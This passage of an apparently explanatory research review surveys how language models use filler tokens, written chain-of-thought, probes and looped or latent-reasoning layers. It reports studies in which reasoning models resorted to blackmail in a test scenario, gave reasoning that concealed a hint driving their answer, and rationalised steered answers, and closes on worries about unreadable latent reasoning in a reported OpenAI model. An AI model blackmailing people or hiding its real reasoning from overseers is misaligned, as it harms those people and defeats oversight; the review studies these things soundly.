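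With contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B found the right value 81 per cent of the time when it was given the key and 27 per cent of the time when it had to work the key out. Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, scored 73 and 53 per cent. With contexts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, Llama's scores on the two tasks fell to 26 and 2 per cent, and Qwen's to 37 and 15 per cent. The longer contexts also contained more keys and values that the model could confuse with the right ones, so this doesn't test the effect of length alone.

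Mistakes in the maths explain little of the difference. Whitecross and Rahimi took cases in which the model had solved the problem correctly, stopped it as it began to look up the value, and supplied the right key along with the exact text that came just before the value. The model then only had to copy a few characters. In the shorter contexts, Llama still got them right only 41 per cent of the time, and Qwen did no better than it had without the help.

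The number of extra tokens doesn't explain it either. Qwen wrote only about 400 more tokens when it had to reason, a small addition to most of these contexts. Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the content of the reasoning interferes with copying because it resembles the material the model has to find.

Training can reduce this weakness, so it isn't a fixed limit of the transformer design. Whitecross and Rahimi trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to mark the points where it needed to quote from its context, and they restricted its output at those points to exact passages from that context. Its accuracy on tasks that required reasoning before retrieval rose from 23.0 to 97.6 per cent in shorter contexts and from 7.5 to 86.3 per cent in longer ones. The skill carried over to contexts many times longer than the training examples, which were at most about 10,000 tokens long.

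### Why dots can help and blank space can hurt

The position of the extra tokens explains a good deal of the difference. In Brauer and colleagues' experiments, dots helped when they came after the question but not when they came before it, with the same models and tasks. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the padding always came before the question. When a model had to add three of 50 variables, all 50 values were available at the blank positions, but the question specifying which three to add was not, so the padding couldn't help the way the dots after the question did.

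This explains the lack of a gain but not the loss, which probably has more to do with the number of tokens. In the earlier example of an attention head that scores one relevant token 5 higher than the rest, adding 50 dots to a context of 1,000 tokens reduces that token's share of the attention from 12.9 to 12.4 per cent, but adding 30,000 blank spaces reduces it to 0.5 per cent. Distance also does harm on its own, as the masking test showed. A few dozen dots would do very little harm of either kind, and their benefit could easily outweigh it. The fall in accuracy that Brauer and colleagues saw with very long filler might have occurred because the harm had begun to outweigh the benefit.

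The tasks also differed in how much the models could gain from filler tokens. Brauer and colleagues chose short calculations and forbade any written working, so blank positions were the only place for extra computation. Du and colleagues let their models reason step by step about the variables and write whole programs, which made dots less useful because the models could write down intermediate results.

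Models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more show the clearest gains from filler, while models with seven or eight billion show the most consistent losses from padding. Size can't be the only factor, since Qwen 3 480B hardly benefited from filler. Training probably also affects whether a model learns to use blank positions and how well it copes with long gaps.

We can't say how much each of these factors contributes without an experiment that tests short and long padding in each position, using the same models and tasks throughout. Until then, the most reasonable reading is that extra tokens have a benefit that depends on their position and soon levels off as more are added, and that they also do harm that tends to grow with their number.

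### What remains of length-independence

Length-independence is false as a general claim about language models. Meaningless filler alone raised DeepSeek V3's score on equations from 31 to 61 per cent, and blank spaces lowered Llama's multiple-choice score by 20 points. Narrower claims can still hold. GPT-4o added three variables equally well with up to 30,000 spaces before the question, though its perfect score may mean only that the task was too easy to reveal a small loss. A useful claim of length-independence has to specify the model, the task, the range of lengths and the position of the extra tokens.

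A model's answer can depend on the length of the context without coming from the context. The dots contain no arithmetic and no atomic numbers, so whatever DeepSeek V3 gained from them came from its own weights and the computation that used them. In this case, strong dependence on the context is evidence of internal computation. Similarly, if a model solves a problem from a short prompt but fails when 30,000 spaces come first, the spaces have made it harder for the model to use an ability it already had.

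These experiments used questions with known answers, so they didn't test whether a model can find an idea that people have missed. The filler tests also involved only a few steps. Redwood Research estimates that, without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of solving a maths problem that would take a typical contestant in a selective American school competition 3.5 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model itself judged how long people would need, but solving such problems is still far from producing a research proof.

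Filler tokens might still help a model find an unusual approach, if it can divide its search through known techniques among the filler tokens after the question. An experimenter could test this by asking the model for a method instead of an answer, with and without filler.

In the Erdős case, the prompt was too short for padding to matter much. All of the model's reasoning came after the question, where extra positions can help, but it may have been long enough for distance and competing text to hurt performance. Because that reasoning, unlike filler, also had content, filler experiments alone can't show how much of the model's success came from the extra computation that more tokens allow.

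## What the model's own written reasoning contributes

Written reasoning lets a model carry out calculations too long for one forward pass. But a model can also write out reasons for an answer it had already reached, and the two kinds of text can look identical. For example, a model that writes "17 × 24 = 408, and adding 100 gives 508" may have needed the written 408 to do the addition, or its internal states may have contained 508 before it wrote anything. To find out which, researchers cut or change the text and see whether the answer changes, or they look for the answer inside the network before the text begins.

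### Tests from 2023

Most of these tests originated in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues gave eight multiple-choice tasks to a chat model with 175 billion parameters. They cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. They also had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the first model continue from there. In one algebra problem, the mistake changed "24%" to "20%", and the model then calculated 6 per cent instead of 7.2 and chose a wrong option. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so its benefit probably didn't come from information hidden in the phrasing.

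The results varied by task. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time and raised accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent. On school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time, and the model was already 96 per cent accurate on the easier set without written reasoning.

A model can also depend on its written reasoning without becoming much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, the model's answers depended on the reasoning more than they did in any other task except algebra, yet accuracy rose by only one percentage point. The reasoning must have turned nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

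The model in these experiments wrote about four sentences per question. Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and their developers have trained them to use those tokens, so the 2023 figures are weak evidence about them.

### Stopping a current model early

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three recent open models after every sentence and made the models answer. The questions came from mathematics competitions, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. The researchers kept only cases in which the model answered incorrectly without reasoning and became much more confident in the right answer with reasoning.

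Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which the researchers call the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. That model reached the boundary after 43 to 68 per cent of its reasoning, depending on the test, while Google's Gemma 4 reached it after 13 to 23 per cent. In much of the text after the boundary, the model checked or questioned an answer that it then kept.

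To test whether the model used the text on each side of the boundary, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in it by 1 to 5. They did this with gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, a competition for strong American school students. The model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs when they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95 per cent when they changed the same share after it.

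This is good evidence that the earlier text influenced the answers, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between the earlier and later text. The researchers removed the later text altogether when they altered the earlier numbers, but left the early reasoning intact for the model to read when they altered the later ones. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed 28 per cent of the answers, which doesn't fit the claim that these steps have "little to no influence".

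Scalena and colleagues left out questions the model could answer immediately, which are the cases in which reasoning matters least. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) included such questions in *Reasoning Theater*. They predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from unfinished reasoning in three ways: forcing the model to answer, using a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal states), and asking a different language model that could read only the text.

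On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the answer was clear from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues measured an average difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement of 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two tests differed less for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

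How much a model relies on its written reasoning depends on the model's size as well as the task's difficulty. Across versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, the probe could generally predict the larger models' MMLU answers earlier. Similarly, Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models depended less on their reasoning on most tasks. A large model may therefore not need a paragraph of reasoning that a small model needs.

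### Replacing a step

Inserting a mistake is an imperfect test because the model may ignore or correct a sentence it would never have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem in four reasoning models, using a scenario where a model might resort to blackmail. Inserting handwritten sentences that argued against blackmail, or sentences copied from other reasoning, hardly changed how often blackmail happened. The researchers then generated many continuations from the same point and picked one in which the model itself expressed the intended thought. These replacements had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Tests that insert text from elsewhere can therefore underestimate how much a model depends on its reasoning.

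Deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may write it again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. Sentences that set out a plan were hard to remove, but removing them had a large effect. *Thought Anchors* (2025) adds that when the model regenerates a calculation step, it usually writes another calculation step, while it often replaces a planning sentence with something else. If an unusual method enters through the written reasoning, a planning sentence is a likely place to look for it.

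Macar and colleagues also showed that text can pass on the influence of something no longer in the context. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong option, and collected reasoning that ended in that option without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the wrong option. No single sentence accounted for most of the effect, so the hint seems to have worked through many small choices about what to recall and whether to reconsider.

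However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes four models that sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong reasoning. This happened about as often on newly invented problems, so the models can't simply have memorised the answers.

### Answers decided before the first word

If a model settles on an answer before it starts reasoning, its internal states at that point should predict the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on five small models from 2024 and four kinds of yes-or-no question. The researchers recorded each model's internal state, a vector, at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged the vectors that led to "yes" and those that led to "no" separately, and used the difference between the two averages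 as a probe.

The probe's score is how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored at least 0.988 on spotting anachronisms and 0.993 on judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task, for example, rose from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent when the model wrote out its reasoning.

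Steering the model by adding the probe's direction to its internal states as it wrote often reversed its answer. In one example, a model steered towards "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then used this to defend its answer. Such reasoning is clearly a rationalization. But the researchers kept steering while the model wrote the answer itself, which may have changed some answers directly rather than through the reasoning. In one model trained to reason at length, the probe had some success in predicting answers, but steering rarely changed them.

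Written reasoning can also change an answer the model reached early. On anachronism questions, the models usually gave the same answer when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. But every model changed more than half its answers when given reasoning that supported the other answer.

A probe that seems to detect the model's conclusion may also be detecting only the next word the model will write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model considers several named candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify the name it was about to write 96.6 per cent of the time. A probe of the same kind, trained to find the final answer at the same position, was right 22.1 per cent of the time, compared with 18.6 per cent for guessing.

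This doesn't overturn the results on easy questions. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with its reasoning mode on, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. They changed the model, the task and the probe together, so they can't say which change reversed the result. Their MMLU result agrees with Boppana and colleagues' finding that models often settle MMLU answers early.

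### Counting tokens that settle late

Chen and colleagues took a different approach by counting deep-thinking tokens, as described earlier. A token is deep-thinking if its logit-lens prediction first comes close to the final one in roughly the last 15 per cent of the layers. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of all tokens in the answer that are deep-thinking.

"Close" means a distance of 0.5 or less, where the distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions *p* and *q*, it is

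*D* = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − ½*H*(*p*) − ½*H*(*q*),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. In bits, *D* runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

Imagine a ten-layer model that has written "3 + 5 =" and is about to write "8". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that it only ever considers "7" and "8":

| Layer | Probability of "8" | Distance from final layer |
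|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 |

At layer 9, the average of that layer's distribution and the final layer's gives "8" a probability of 0.75 and has an entropy of 0.81. Subtracting half of each layer's entropy, which is 0.5 for layer 9 and zero for the final layer, leaves a distance of 0.31. The token settles at layer 9, where the deep zone starts in a ten-layer model (0.85 × 10, rounded up), so it counts as deep. If the other four tokens of "3 + 5 = 8" settled at earlier layers, the ratio of deep tokens would be 0.2.

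The definition doesn't account for changes after a prediction first comes close to the final one. A prediction that comes close at layer 4, moves away and returns at layer 9 counts as settled at layer 4, although it was arguably revised more than most.

Chen and colleagues tested the ratio on two sizes of GPT-OSS, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and on one DeepSeek and one Qwen model. The table shows how closely GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy followed answer length and the ratio. HMMT is another mathematics competition.

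| Effort | Measure | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Length | −0.17 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Low | Ratio | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Medium | Length | −0.68 | −0.37 | −0.79 | −0.34 |
| Medium | Ratio | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| High | Length | −0.76 | −0.96 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| High | Ratio | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

At low effort, longer answers were usually more accurate, but at high effort they were much less accurate. The overall average correlation of −0.594 for length therefore doesn't show that the direction changes with effort. The ratio did less well in other settings, such as GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, where its correlation with accuracy was between −0.19 and 0.25 on the three mathematics competitions.

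The ratio's lead over simpler measures may not be good evidence that it is better. Its average correlation was 0.687, compared with 0.605 for self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely. Two other measures, average log probability and negative perplexity, always rank answers in the same order, because one is an increasing function of the other, but their average correlations were 0.527 and 0.219. Changing only the spacing between scores can therefore move the correlation by about 0.3, much more than the ratio's lead of 0.08.

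Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to choose between answers. They generated 48 answers per question, kept the half with the highest ratios in their first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort scored 94.7 per cent on AIME 2025 this way, compared with 92.7 per cent for a vote among all 48. The difference is less than one problem in a set of 30. Choosing by self-certainty gave 87.3 per cent. The ratio also beat self-certainty on the other two competitions, but not on GPQA-Diamond.

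The ratio can't show whether the model needed the text it wrote, because it only describes how the network produced each token, and nobody in the study removed tokens to see what would change. The fact that 50 tokens were enough suggests that the ratio partly reflects how an answer begins, perhaps whether the model starts calculating straight away, rather than how much reasoning follows.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

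In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared different stopping points within the same reasoning to keep the question's difficulty fixed. They stopped six open models about every 256 tokens and generated 16 answers from each point. On average, 64.3 per cent of the reasoning came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end was 9 percentage points below its peak.

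Some of this loss is probably noise. The reasoning averaged 8,281 tokens, which gives about 32 stopping points. If a model had a 50 per cent chance of being right at each point, the best of 32 scores, each based on 16 answers, would still be about 75 per cent. The method would then show a loss of 25 points even though the model's accuracy had not changed. The other finding, that most later steps left accuracy as it was, is safer.

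A more direct test is to change how much a model reasons. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about what characters in a story believe. The hardest set, HiToM, includes up to four levels of nested belief, as in "Where does Anna think Ben thinks Carl thinks Dana thinks the apple is?" OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 69.3 per cent at its highest. Qwen3-8B scored 55.8 per cent without its reasoning mode and 48.1 per cent with it. When the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6 per cent.

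A limit on output length weakens these figures as evidence that long reasoning does harm. Wherever they could, Gong and colleagues limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens. A model still reasoning at that point would have given no answer and would presumably have been marked wrong. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about the length of 2,048 tokens of English. The limit may therefore have caused many of the failures, and stopping the reasoning at 1,500 tokens may have helped mainly by leaving room for an answer.

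Other results from the study are harder to explain this way. DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning mode, scored 72.3 per cent on HiToM when asked to think step by step and 66.5 per cent when not, so a moderate amount of writing helped. On the fourth-level questions, Qwen3-32B got 49 right only with its reasoning mode, 39 right only without it, and 58 right both ways. The output limit might account for some of the 39 but not for the 49. Reasoning seems to change which questions the model can answer as well as how many.

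### Depth in the text, or more chances

Written reasoning, when it helps, may do so in either of two ways. The depth may come from the text, with each step building on results that the model could not have reached in one pass. Or the network may have a fixed skill that works only some of the time, and a longer text gives it more chances to work. If a single attempt finds the right idea 5 per cent of the time, 48 independent attempts will find it at least once in 91 per cent of cases, even though no attempt builds on another.

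The number-altering experiment favours the first explanation. If early reasoning only gave the model more attempts, changing a fifth of the numbers in it shouldn't reverse so many answers. The results on GPQA-Diamond also favour it, because neither the probes nor the forced answers did much better than chance at the start.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that internal states are important. It cites work in which strengthening a few internal features improved accuracy without asking the model to write out steps. In larger models, the gain was close to that from writing them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a related experiment that copied single internal states from written reasoning into a run where the model answered directly. This recovered the answer for 17 per cent of the states in Llama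 3.1 8B and 28 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B. The model can sometimes reach the answer from one such state, but it may have needed the written reasoning to produce that state.

Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b often became confident of one answer, then dropped it before reaching a different final answer. Separate runs on the same mathematics problem mostly produced the same discarded answers. This pattern would fit repeated attempts, since the network may have a small set of candidate answers for each problem and work through them in writing. But some of these "answers" may be intermediate results that any correct solution would pass through.

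Dividing the same number of tokens among many short attempts would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model is searching for one lucky idea, this should work almost as well as one long attempt, provided something can recognise the idea when it appears. It should fail if the problem requires a hundred dependent steps, because no short attempt is long enough to complete them.

Finding a new proof probably involves both. In the Erdős case, the long reasoning gave GPT-5.4 Pro many chances to come up with the new chain and room to check it. The experiments above can't separate these two stages because they mostly score a short final answer, such as a number or one of four options. An equivalent experiment for a proof would stop the reasoning at intervals and ask the model which method it would use.

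## Models that repeat layers before writing

When a reasoning model writes more, it gets both a longer context and more sequential computation, so it is hard to tell which one helped. Some newer models, called looped or recurrent-depth models, separate the two by passing their internal state through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. An experimenter can increase the number of loops while keeping the prompt, weights and tools the same. If the next token improves, the improvement must come from internal computation. Looped models are therefore the most direct test of whether a model's depth comes from inside the network.

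### A block that runs many times

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe one such model, Huginn, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers, and it chooses each token in four stages:

1. Two layers turn the tokens into vectors, *e*, with one vector for each position.
2. The system fills a second set of vectors, the state *s*₀, with random numbers.
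3. A block of four layers, *R*, combines *e* with the current state to produce a new state, *s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁). The system repeats this *r* times.
4. Two more layers turn the last state into a probability for each possible next token.

A token therefore passes through 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers, which is 8 layers with one loop and 132 with 32 loops. Each loop takes a result from the top of the block back to the bottom without turning it into a word, which an ordinary transformer can't do within a forward pass.

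The block receives *e* again in every loop so that it keeps working on the same question. A similar method finds √2 by starting with a guess *g* and repeatedly replacing it with the average of *g* and 2/*g*. A guess of 1 becomes 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Each round uses the original number, 2, as well as the latest guess, and after a few rounds the answer barely changes. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with a random number of loops, averaging about 32, so that it would work with many different loop counts.

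Loops add no tokens to the context, but they take extra time and memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that they have to run one after another, which delays every token, and that standard software stores separate keys and values for each loop.

### Accuracy as the loops increase

The table gives Huginn's accuracy, in per cent, with different numbers of loops. Guessing would score 25 per cent on every test except WinoGrande, where it would score 50.

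| Test | 1 loop | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (recall of science facts) | 47.1 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 34.9 | 57.2 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 49.4 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 23.6 | 23.3 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 31.4 |

Huginn's recall of science facts stopped improving after about 16 loops, and most of the gain came in the first four. Its MMLU scores stayed near chance for the first eight loops and were still rising at 32. Extra loops made the largest difference in school mathematics, where it got nothing right with one loop and 34.8 per cent right with 32. It could write out its steps both times, so the written steps were useless without enough internal computation. The result can't show how much each contributed, because the extra loops also changed what the model wrote.

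The scores for one loop exaggerate the benefit of looping. Huginn almost always ran many more loops in training, so stopping after one cuts its computation short. Geiping and colleagues also trained a matching model without loops, which is a fairer comparison. After each had trained on 180 billion tokens, the looped model scored 9.0 per cent on school mathematics and the non-looped model scored 1.8 per cent. On SciQ, they scored 80.6 and 73.2 per cent. The looped model did far more computation per token, so these results show that extra internal computation helped, but not that looping is the best way to add it.

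The number of useful loops also depended on the prompt. On a harder set of science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question. With one worked example in the prompt, it improved until about 20 loops, and with 25 to 50 examples, until about 32. So even in a model where an experimenter can vary internal computation separately, the benefit of more computation depends on how much context there is to process.

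Geiping and colleagues go further and suggest that looped models have less room to memorise facts but more capacity to reason about facts in the context. Their evidence is that Huginn's score on another science test rose by 11 points when the prompt included a relevant fact. But this gain was not unusual, because the ordinary models they tested gained between 5 and 12.6 points from the same help.

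### Where the gains stop

If a model had learned a step that it could repeat indefinitely, extra loops would let it solve longer problems. Most looped models don't seem to have learned such a step. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) tested Ouro-1.4B, which was trained with four loops. The model scored 44.0 per cent with one loop, 79.5 with two, 75.5 with three and 77.0 with four. That test had only 200 questions, so the last three scores are hard to tell apart. In a larger test, running six loops instead of four lowered its score by at least 12 points. Another looped model in the same study, Recurrent-OLMo-2, kept its accuracy across different numbers of loops.

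*SanSi* (2026) tested the idea more directly with puzzles longer than any in training, including one about swapping objects, like the cups described earlier. The model used eight loops in training. Running it with sixteen doubled the sequential computation but barely changed its score on the longer swap puzzles, which went from 63.7 to 64.0 per cent. Its average over all tasks fell from 72.0 to 70.1 per cent.

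Training with more loops doesn't always help either. In *Parcae* (2026), models trained with an average of more than eight loops did worse than those trained with eight, possibly because training took a shortcut and adjusted the weights using only the last few loops. Using more loops to adjust the weights improved a model trained with an average of 20. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) found that plain looping quickly became unstable as the number of loops rose. With a more stable design, the gains gradually leveled off, and the average score on seven tests was highest at 12 loops.

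A loop is also worth less than the same number of new layers. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained models with one, two, four and eight loops and measured how well they predicted text. They found that a looped model performs like an ordinary one with

*N*(outside) + *r*^0.46 × *N*(block)

parameters, where *N*(block) is the number in the repeated block and *N*(outside) is the number in the rest of the network. If loops were as good as new layers, the exponent would be 1, and if they were useless, it would be 0. Four loops multiply the block's value by 4^0.46, or about 1.9. In their example, a looped model with 410 million parameters matches an ordinary one with 580 million but costs as much to train as one with a billion. These figures imply a block of about 190 million parameters and 220 million outside it, since 220 + 1.9 × 190 is about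 580 and 220 + 4 × 190 is about 980.

Repeating layers mainly saves memory. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compared a looped model with an ordinary 3.9-billion-parameter model that needed the same computation to run. The looped model had 37 per cent as many parameters and came close to the ordinary model on reasoning and reading comprehension, but took 1.4 times as much compute to train. Looping may help reasoning more than text prediction. In *Learning from Recurrence* (2026), every looped model outperformed a non-looped control on school mathematics, with no more additional training than the control's 50 billion tokens.

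### Feeding a state back as the next input

Another design repeats the whole network instead of a block in the middle. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) describe one, Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. The model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. After a fixed number of these latent steps, it returns to writing words.

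A latent step can carry much more information than a written token, but it also adds a position to the context, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes in comparing this design with repeated layers. Later positions can attend to it, although people can't read it. Coconut therefore separates internal computation from context less cleanly than a looped block does, because it replaces written reasoning with latent steps that also lengthen the context.

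Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, first on written solutions and then on versions that replaced more and more of the writing with latent steps. Without this gradual replacement, the latent steps didn't help. They tested the model on school mathematics and on two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA, which give a list of facts such as "every yumpus is a rempus" and ask what follows. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

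| Method | School mathematics | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Pause tokens with Coconut's training | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |

Coconut's score on ProsQA does not seem to be strong evidence for latent reasoning. Pause tokens (last row) can't pass results back to the first layer, yet they did just as well on both sets of puzzles, so the gradual training was probably responsible for most of the gain. In mathematics, the model scored ten points higher with latent steps than with pause tokens, but still lower than with written reasoning.

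### What the latent steps compute

Hao and colleagues argue that Coconut solves ProsQA by searching several routes at once. They interrupted the latent steps and made the model continue in words. After one latent step, it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to one of four possible next links. After two, it gave 0.87 to a link on a different route. They compare this to a breadth-first search, which extends every branch by one step before going further along any of them.

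In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested whether the model needs that search. They cut the latent steps short in Coconut and in CODI, which trains a model's latent steps to lead to the same internal state as written reasoning would. On both sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no latent steps. They also trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent steps, so that all three modes had the same training. In these models, the latent steps made a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points on the puzzles. So probabilities that look like a search can appear in steps the answer doesn't depend on.

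School mathematics did require latent steps, and the steps were easy to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the ten highest-ranked tokens from the logit lens at each step and searched them for a complete correct solution in the right order. For a question about the total time spent on three ten-minute crosswords and eight five-minute sudokus, the numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in that order across the latent steps. Across four models, they found a correct solution in 65 to 93 per cent of the problems the model got right and in 24 to 36 per cent of those it got wrong. When they searched for solutions taken from other problems, they found them in 2 to 8 per cent.

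In the range of 65 to 93 per cent, a number counts as present if it was in the question. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe required every number to appear in the latent steps, the figure was 65 per cent for one model and 8 to 17 per cent for the other three, whose latent steps mostly contained results without the numbers that produced them. To check that the readings reflected real calculations, they changed numbers in the question and looked for matching changes in the latent steps. For 67 per cent of the most readable model's correct answers, a whole solution passed three such checks per step. All four models had learned from written solutions, which may be why their latent steps resemble written ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model that learns latent reasoning in its main training may be harder to read.

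For *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained small CODI models on longer chains of arithmetic. The model starts with a number, multiplies it by the next one, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. Given 6, 9 and 4, it should get 5 (the remainder of 55) and then 21. In chains of two or three operations, the researchers could read every intermediate result in the latent steps. They also damaged an early input and tried to repair the calculation by copying in an internal state from an undamaged run. This restored the right answer only when they copied the state in at the start of the latent steps. Later steps still contained the intermediate result, but it did not affect the answer in this test.

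With four or more operations, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable, even in chains of 31. Giving the model up to 20 latent steps didn't reliably make the earlier ones readable. Liang and Pan show that the task itself discards information, so this may not be a failure to reason in sequence. For example, if the multiplier is 10, starting from 3 or from 8 gives the same result, 31. About 59 per cent of the possible multipliers share a factor with 50 and merge different starting points in this way, so a model can often predict the answer from the last few numbers.

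When the divisor was a prime number such as 41, no operation discarded anything. Accuracy dropped sharply, and on long chains the readable intermediate result also disappeared. The models had apparently learned the shortcut but not the whole calculation.

In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found a procedure that extends to longer problems. They trained five versions of a four-layer model on puzzles like those in ProsQA, where the model must say which of two items is reachable from a starting point by following links. The training puzzles required three to six links. On puzzles requiring seven to twelve, two versions with latent steps were the most accurate and a version with written reasoning was the least accurate. The latent versions learned only from questions and answers, without worked solutions.

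Cheng and Zhang examined how the most accurate version worked by redirecting two links in a puzzle so that the other answer became correct. They then copied one latent state from the altered run into the original run. Copying the state from an early latent step could change the answer when the altered links were close to the starting point, but only a later step's state could do so when they were further along. The model seems to have kept a record of the items it could reach and extended it with each step. It could handle twelve links in six latent steps, so it must have covered more than one link at a time.

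Cheng and Zhang also identified the eight of the model's 20 attention heads and feed-forward blocks that contributed most to this computation. Running the latent steps with only these eight gave the same answer as the full model on 90.9 per cent of the longer puzzles, compared with 55.8 per cent for a random set of eight. This is much stronger evidence than a readable intermediate state, because it shows that the model reused the same components on problems longer than those it was trained on.

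The comparison with written reasoning is less convincing. Cheng and Zhang built the longer puzzles by a different method, which removed clues found in the training puzzles. For instance, the right answer in training tended to have fewer links pointing to it. The written-reasoning model relied on such clues, so it may have failed because they were missing rather than because the puzzles were longer. The study also didn't include a looped transformer like Huginn.

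The results may differ because only some of the models had an easier way to get the answer. CODI could reread the question after its latent steps, and it copied the last number directly from the question. In Cheng and Zhang's clearest example, the model could not reread the question, so its latent states had to contain everything it needed. The evidence of a step-by-step search was weaker in another version that could reread it. Extra internal steps make a longer calculation possible, but a model may still learn to use a shortcut during training.

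This kind of search is more like finding a proof than answering a two-hop question, because the model has to explore routes that may lead nowhere. But unlike Price's prompt, the puzzle lists every link in advance, and none of the studies of latent steps tested a problem that left out a link.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Until September 2026, looped models were mostly limited to academic research. On 1 September, The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth. Hashim attributes the claim to one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post written the next day, The Information had compared OpenAI's approach to Huginn and said that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the model's written reasoning readable.

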